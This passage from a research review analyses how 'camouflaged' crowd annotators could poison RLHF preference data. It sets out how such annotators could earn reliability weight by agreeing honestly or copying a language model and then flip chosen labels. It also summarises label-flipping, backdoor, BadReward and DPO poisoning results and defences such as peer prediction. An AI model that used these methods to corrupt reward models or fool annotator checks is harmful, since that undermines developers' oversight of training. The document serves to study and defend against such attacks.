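This rule penalizes exaggeration. A labeler who believes that A has a 70% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 70%, and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Hao and Duan prove that labelers who want to maximize their total weight do best by reporting their true beliefs. They also prove that the system's average loss approaches that of the best single labeler over time, whereas equal weights can leave a permanent gap. Using the median report also fails, because labelers who want the system to pick their answer would all converge on some arbitrary number.

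The proof assumes that labelers value weight for its own sake, but a camouflaged attacker builds up weight to give later false reports more influence. With 100 labelers, 100 rounds and 50 comparisons per round, the recommended α is about 0.20. One completely false report raises the attacker's average squared error for the round by at most 0.02, which reduces their weight by about 0.4%. An attacker who needs only a few false reports would therefore lose very little weight.

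*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) separates work on strategic labelers, who respond to incentives, from work on adversarial corruption. A camouflaged attacker falls between these categories, since they respond to incentives but want something the rule doesn't measure. Hao and Duan tested their method only on simulated labelers with randomly generated preferences. The method also needs customers to reveal later which response was better, which may work for a bad product recommendation but probably not for a subtle political slant.

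### One label per comparison

Truth inference compares workers who answered the same item, but many comparisons in preference data have only one label. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) traces this to an assumption that preferences don't depend on who is asked or how, so one annotation per pair is enough. Chhan and colleagues note that public preference datasets typically lack annotator identities and multiple labels per comparison, partly because of cost.

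When a comparison has only one label, an attacker has nobody to outvote, and the false label enters the training data directly. A good record then mostly helps by keeping the account from being removed. Weight matters again when the reward model combines many similar comparisons, as in the 20% example.

The developer can still estimate an annotator's reliability by checking how often they agree with the reward model's predictions. But the model is trained on the same labels, so if attackers supply most of the labels on a narrow topic, their false labels count as correct, just as in truth inference.

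### Disagreement can be honest

Two sensible people can prefer different answers to the same question, even if they should agree on whether a photograph shows an owl or a falcon. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes several roles that annotators might play. If they stand in for the developer or report facts, agreement is a reasonable test of quality. But if they represent the views of a population, removing people for disagreeing may remove the information the developer wanted.

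Even a single annotator can be inconsistent without bad intent. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings that the same person gave to identical or very similar content. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PRISM, one of the two datasets, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the similar pairs they rated.

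In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the less consistent annotators flipped the majority judgment for 18.6% of the prompts. A developer's choice of which annotators to trust can therefore change what a model treats as harmful, even without an attack.

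That figure doesn't show that the filtered judgments are better. The removed annotators may have been careless, or they may have held more permissive views and expressed them inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting would improve a reward model.

### Corruption spreads beyond the labeled items

In truth inference, a false label mostly affects the item it concerns. A reward model scores responses that no annotator has seen, so a pattern in the false labels can affect those scores too. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with about 102,000 comparisons from safety-oriented datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features people can interpret, to find the comparisons that taught safety most strongly. They then reversed some of those labels, trained new reward models, and scored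 them on a separate benchmark. The table gives the results for the smaller of their two models.

| Labels reversed | Safety score, chosen labels | Safety score, random labels | Chat score, chosen labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 83.1 | 93.2 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 79.7 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 78.1 | 92.0 | 87.7 |
| 5% | 71.8 | 92.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing about 510 well-chosen labels lowered the safety score by nine points, while reversing ten times as many at random did not lower it. The chat score hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general quality would have missed the damage.

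The smallest attack in the table is about the size of a camouflaged one. Accounts that supply 5% of the labels and lie on 10% of them would reverse 0.5% of the dataset and keep a 90% accuracy record. But Shi and colleagues used a trained reward model to help choose which comparisons to reverse, and they could choose from the whole dataset. Under random assignment, the camouflaged accounts would receive only about 26 of the 510 most valuable comparisons and would have to reverse less valuable ones for the rest. The damage would probably be smaller than nine points.

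Wu also found that it matters which labels are reversed. Reversing a random 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between good and bad responses in a small reward model, while a larger model required 33%. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score differences nearly eliminated the gap in both models, but reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it largely intact.

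This doesn't fully agree with the result by Shi and colleagues, who did the most harm by reversing the comparisons with the clearest safety signal. The two studies used different data and measured different things. If close comparisons are the most valuable targets, a camouflaged annotator benefits, because honest people disagree about those anyway.

Ordinary checks may not reveal corrupted preference labels. In Wu's experiment, reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy on comparisons by only 0.9 points. Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each prompt. With half the labels reversed, a clean reward model rated the picks no better than random choices, but the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses increased. A statistical comparison with a clean model can detect corruption, but developers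 seldom have a model they know to be clean.

### What poisoning experiments have achieved

Most research on poisoned preference data is about backdoors, in which a model behaves normally until a prompt contains a certain trigger. *GREAT* (2025) summarizes studies from 2023 and 2024 in which poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough to steer a model. Some of these attacks add new comparisons or trigger phrases, which an annotator who only chooses between two displayed responses can't do.

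Corruption can spread beyond the labeled items, as in the safety experiment, but it doesn't always spread far. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which 10% of the comparisons used for DPO were poisoned. After training, two models preferred the attacker's response in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned comparisons, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. The attack's success on new prompts also rose, but stayed limited. One possible reason is that DPO only has to make the attacker's response more likely than the alternative, and that response can still be unlikely.

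BadReward, Duan and colleagues' attack on image generators, works even when every annotator is honest. The attacker slightly alters a good image so that it looks the same to people but resembles a different concept to the network that processes images for the reward model, then submits it for comparison with a worse image. Honest annotators should pick the altered image because it looks better, and the reward model learns to score the hidden concept higher. With 2% of the data poisoned, one reward model scored bloody images of traffic accidents higher in 98% of comparisons, up from 26%. After an image generator was trained on poisoned preferences, up to 97% of its responses to trigger prompts contained the attacker's concept.

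Duan and colleagues also found that developers of image generators collect preferences from crowds, test labelers on questions with known answers, and filter out comparisons with small differences or poor text. The altered images would pass these tests, since the honest answer is also the one the attacker wants. Weighting annotators by reliability wouldn't help either, and might strengthen the attack by giving careful people more influence. The researchers say they assumed access to the crowd and couldn't verify that assumption. They also consider direct control over preference labels unrealistic in crowdsourcing, but a camouflaged annotator needs to control only their own labels.

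Switching to DPO doesn't remove the risk. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) gives an attack on DPO whose guarantees don't depend on a separate reward model. Training on rewards that a program can check leaves an attacker no preference labels to corrupt, as *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out. This works for mathematics and code, but a program can't check whether a product recommendation is fair.

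### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have added camouflaged annotators to a reliability-weighted preference dataset, trained a model on it, and measured the model's behavior on the targeted topic. The claim that the attack carries over is therefore an inference from the formulas, the attacks on ordinary labels, and the poisoning experiments.

The closest test is by Shejole and colleagues, who developed a successor to Crowd-BT. In their model, the probability that a worker prefers A to B is 1/(1 + exp(−cd)), where d is A's score minus B's and c runs from −1 for a worker who reverses every preference to 1 for an ideal one. They used about 250,000 real comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older, and added simulated bad workers until these made up 44% of the crowd. Some of the simulated workers answered at random, some always favored one side of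 the screen, and some gave reversed answers. Methods that estimate each worker's reliability held up best, while plain Bradley–Terry lost much of its accuracy.

As in truth inference, these results show that weights work well against people who are consistently bad. They provide little evidence about people who give bad answers deliberately but only occasionally, and Shejole and colleagues leave RLHF to future work. Without the added workers, their method ordered 79.2% of the pairs of faces correctly, compared with 79.0% for plain Bradley–Terry. On that dataset, a developer who expected camouflaged attackers and few spammers would lose almost no accuracy by weighting everyone equally.

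MultiPref is suitable for a first version of the missing experiment because it identifies its annotators and has several votes per comparison. A researcher could add accounts that vote with the consensus except in comparisons involving one company, train one model with RGPO and another with votes weighted equally, and ask both for product recommendations.

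## Do language models make the disguise cheaper?

To earn a high weight, a camouflaged attacker has to agree with honest workers on every item the attacker isn't targeting. This used to require doing the work well or seeing other workers' answers. A language model that predicts the majority label could replace both. Its only input is the item, so even an attacker who sees only their own tasks could use one.

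On many labeling tasks, current models predict people's answers well enough to pass for an ordinary worker. They seldom match the 98% record in the earlier examples, and they do worst on items people disagree about.

### Clear and contested labels

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three political science PhD students classify the same texts using the same instructions. The texts came from 14 published studies, and each task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text concerned taxes. On the seven tasks where the students agreed with one another most, the models matched a student's label 89% of the time when the other two students agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when they didn't.

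With three students and two possible labels, the 66% is also how often the models chose the majority label when the students split two to one. The rate works out to about 93% when the students were unanimous, and it is about 88% over all the texts.

A worker who copied a model with an 88% record would have a log-odds weight of 2.0, equal to the combined weight of 2.4 honest workers who are each right 70% of the time. Copying wouldn't give an attacker much advantage over careful people, since the students agreed with one another about as often as the models agreed with them. But Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the students considerably less than the models did, so an attacker with a model probably has the most to gain in a crowd like this one.

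Other studies show a similar gap between clear and contested items. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted the human consensus on 3.8% of cases where annotators were confident and 28.6% of cases where they were unsure, although there were only 21 unsure cases. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a model judged whether AI responses broke specific rules. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 88.9%.

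Models do worse when the categories are vague. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that three models matched the most common human label on only 63% to 71% of texts that people had classified as factual, opinion or mixed, though they did fairly well on the factual ones. Combining the votes of several models helps in general, but *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that satire remained difficult.

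### Preferences are harder to predict

Preferences between AI responses seem harder for models to predict than most labels. Jha (2026, *Whose Gold?*) tested three open models on MultiPref, the dataset used to test RGPO. The models matched the majority of crowd workers on 47% to 54% of comparisons, and the majority of experts on 43% to 47%. These figures include only comparisons on which a model gave the same answer in both response orders, so the models' overall rates may be lower.

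People are not much more consistent on this dataset. Each comparison had two expert judges, who disagreed half the time. Copying one of these models probably wouldn't give an attacker an unusually high reliability weight.

Larger models also had trouble predicting people's preferences. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's response, then asked eight leading models to predict the answers. Even the most stable models reversed about a quarter of their choices when the two versions were shown in the opposite order. A much smaller model trained on some of the human answers did better than all eight. People's preferences are therefore partly predictable, but an attacker would need a good sample of real answers to learn them.

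How well a reward model predicts human preferences also depends on the subject. In *DualEval* (2026), the better of two reward models predicted which response people preferred in 87.5% of math comparisons but only about 74% of coding and general ones, excluding ties.

### Predicting which votes will be close

The attacker also wants to know which items honest workers will disagree about, since those are the easiest to overturn. Language models can help predict this, because their labels tend to differ on the same items. Nakamura and colleagues measured how evenly the 13 models' labels were split on each text, from 0 if they all matched to 0.5 if they were evenly divided. On the seven tasks with higher agreement, the average was 0.08 for texts on which the students were unanimous and 0.25 for texts on which they disagreed.

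*CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports a similar pattern for answers to riddles. When two models disagreed about whether an answer was right, people disagreed 27% of the time, compared with only about 3% when the models agreed.

A language model's predictions are a rough substitute for seeing the votes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step predict the majority label better than they predict the share of people who will disagree with it.

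The platform can use disagreement between models too. Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending people the texts on which models disagree. Collecting extra answers on those texts would protect many of the items an attacker is most likely to choose.

### Workers who use models

Workers started using language models soon after chatbots became popular. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used one for a text summarization task.

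A language model can also complete a survey without a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated survey respondent. One part reads the survey page and enters the answers. The other part, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests), chooses answers that fit an assigned age, education, income and political party, as well as its own earlier answers. Westwood gave the respondent 20 attention checks, each 300 times, with a new persona for every trial. The respondent failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

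The number of such respondents on real platforms is disputed. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 12 detection tests on AI agents and on people who took the survey in person, then applied the five best to seven online platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text.

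Independent experts also built agents to evade detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers didn't know the tests, but never caught a seventh, whose designer had full access to the survey. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues conclude that such an agent couldn't earn money from surveys. But an attacker who wants to corrupt the result might accept losing about $5 per survey.

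*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents, gives much lower figures. It found agents in 11% to 16% of Mechanical Turk responses and at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned bots than of language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool.

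In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that passing a single check is much easier than keeping a believable account on a platform that tracks its members over time. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the point applies to camouflage because an attacker needs accounts that last long enough to earn a reputation.

People who ask a chatbot for help may be far more common than automated respondents. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though this doesn't prove that they used a model. Model use is even harder to measure in labeling, because a worker who copies a model's label leaves no text to analyze.

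### Shared errors look like accuracy

Reliability weights depend on workers making mistakes independently, but workers who copy the same model also copy its mistakes. Suppose five workers each give every item one of two possible labels. Two workers copy a model that is right 70% of the time, and the other three work independently and are each right 70% of the time. The system first takes a majority vote, then sets each worker's weight by how often they agreed with the majority, and takes a second vote using those weights.

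| | Real accuracy | Agreement with majority vote | Resulting weight | Agreement with weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copying worker | 70% | 88% | 1.98 | 100% |
| Each independent worker | 70% | 70% | 0.86 | 58% |

The two copiers always vote together, so they win the majority vote unless all three independent workers oppose them. This makes them look more accurate than they are. Their combined weight is then 3.95, against 2.57 for the independent workers, so the model's answer wins every vote from the second on.

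The majority vote is right 78% of the time, exactly as often as the three independent workers would be without the copiers. The weighted vote is right 70% of the time. Five independent workers with equal votes would be right 84% of the time.

Copiers can cause this damage without being malicious, but an attacker can benefit from it. Suppose the attacker copies the same model on 98% of items and lies about the rest. The attacker's weight is 3.89, while an independent worker who agrees with the consensus 58% of the time has a weight of 0.32. On a targeted item that no other copier labels, the attacker counts for as much as 12 independent workers. If other copiers label the item, they usually protect it, because they also have high weights and vote for the model's answer.

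Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models on two sets of test results. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set and 60% on the other, roughly twice the rate expected by chance, or more. More accurate models were more likely to share errors. The two models in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors.

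Confidence doesn't reliably reveal shared errors either. In a small test described in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence.

### Rewarding what the model doesn't know

A platform can run the same models as its workers, but it can't simply penalize workers who agree with the models, because good workers often do. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of peer prediction that rewards workers for information the model doesn't provide.

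The method, called the conditioned correlated agreement mechanism, applies the peer prediction formula described earlier, but only among items to which the platform's model gave the same label:

1. The platform labels the items, or a sample of them, with a language model.
2. It picks an item the worker answered and another worker who also answered it. If their answers match, the worker gains a point.
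3. It picks another item with the same model label from those the other worker answered. If that answer matches the worker's answer to the original item, the worker loses a point.
4. It repeats this many times and averages the results.

For labels with more than two values, the method can learn from the data which pairs of answers should count as a match.

A worker who always copies the platform's model gives the same answer to every item in a group, so the points the worker gains and loses cancel on average. Independent workers can still gain points, because they tend to agree with one another on the items the model got wrong.

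The next table shows how both methods score the five workers in the example, assuming that the two labels are equally common and that the platform's model gives exactly the same answers as the one the copiers use.

| | Average score, ordinary peer prediction | Average score, conditioned on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Each copying worker | 0.185 | 0 |
| Each independent worker | 0.080 | 0.034 |

Ordinary peer prediction would pay the copiers more than twice as much as the independent workers. The conditioned method reverses the order, but the reward for honest work is small, and it shrinks as the model improves. For two independent workers of accuracy p and a model of accuracy m, the expected score is:

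score = 2m(1 − m)(2p − 1)²

With p = 0.7, the score falls from 0.067 when the model is right 70% of the time to 0.015 when it is right 95% of the time. The platform then needs many more answers to tell an honest worker from a copier. Zhang, Pang and colleagues also warn that if models become much better than people, the method could reward workers for making the same human mistakes.

### Assumptions and results

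The method's main guarantee is that honest work earns the highest expected score. This guarantee holds if, after the platform accounts for its own model's labels, two people's answers are more closely related than a person's answer and a copied one, or two copied ones. In tests with five models, this condition was generally met when the platform used the same model as the copiers. When it used a different model, the copied answers often still had a lot in common with human answers.

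This guarantee covers only workers who are honest on some questions and copy or guess on the rest, regardless of what the honest answer would be. Covering every possible strategy requires the much stronger assumption that the platform's labels explain nearly all of what copied answers have in common with the truth and with one another. This assumption failed in the tests even when the platform and the copiers used the same model.

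To test detection, Zhang, Pang and colleagues replaced some workers in real datasets with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of workers copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a randomly chosen original worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Dawid–Skene | Ordinary peer prediction | Conditioned on the model |
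|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences (MultiPref) | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The improvement was large only on the preference data. In the worst tenth of trials there, Dawid–Skene scored 0.41 or less, meaning it tended to rate cheaters above honest workers. The conditioned method's 10th-percentile score was about 0.77. Dawid–Skene works well when copiers are rare or each uses a different model, because their answers then stand out from the crowd's.

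Labeling half of the items with the model was usually enough to beat ordinary peer prediction. If the platform doesn't know which model the copiers use, it can score each worker against several models and keep the lowest score. The tests used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models, all much weaker than current ones, so the results may not hold today.

Against a camouflaged attacker, the method mainly makes it less useful to copy the platform's model as a disguise, since doing so scores about zero. An attacker who does the work honestly and lies on only a few items still loses very little, as with ordinary peer prediction, but this disguise requires real work.

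### Tests with malicious workers

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested only low-effort cheaters. They consider it impractical for such people to work out an honest answer and then combine it with a model's. They say this often resembles malicious behavior rather than low-effort cheating.

Westwood came closer to testing a camouflaged attack. When told to favor one party, the automated respondent reported about the same mix of political affiliations as before but changed its answers to the key questions. A pro-Republican instruction raised its support for a Republican presidential candidate in 2028 from 38% to 97%. Seven national polls before the 2024 US election had an average of about 1,600 respondents each, and Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 biased respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led in these polls.

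In these experiments, the disguise helps fake respondents stay in the sample, but it doesn't give any of them more influence than a real person has. None of the language-model studies described here tested a worker who uses a model to earn a high reliability weight and then lies about chosen items, though other researchers may have.
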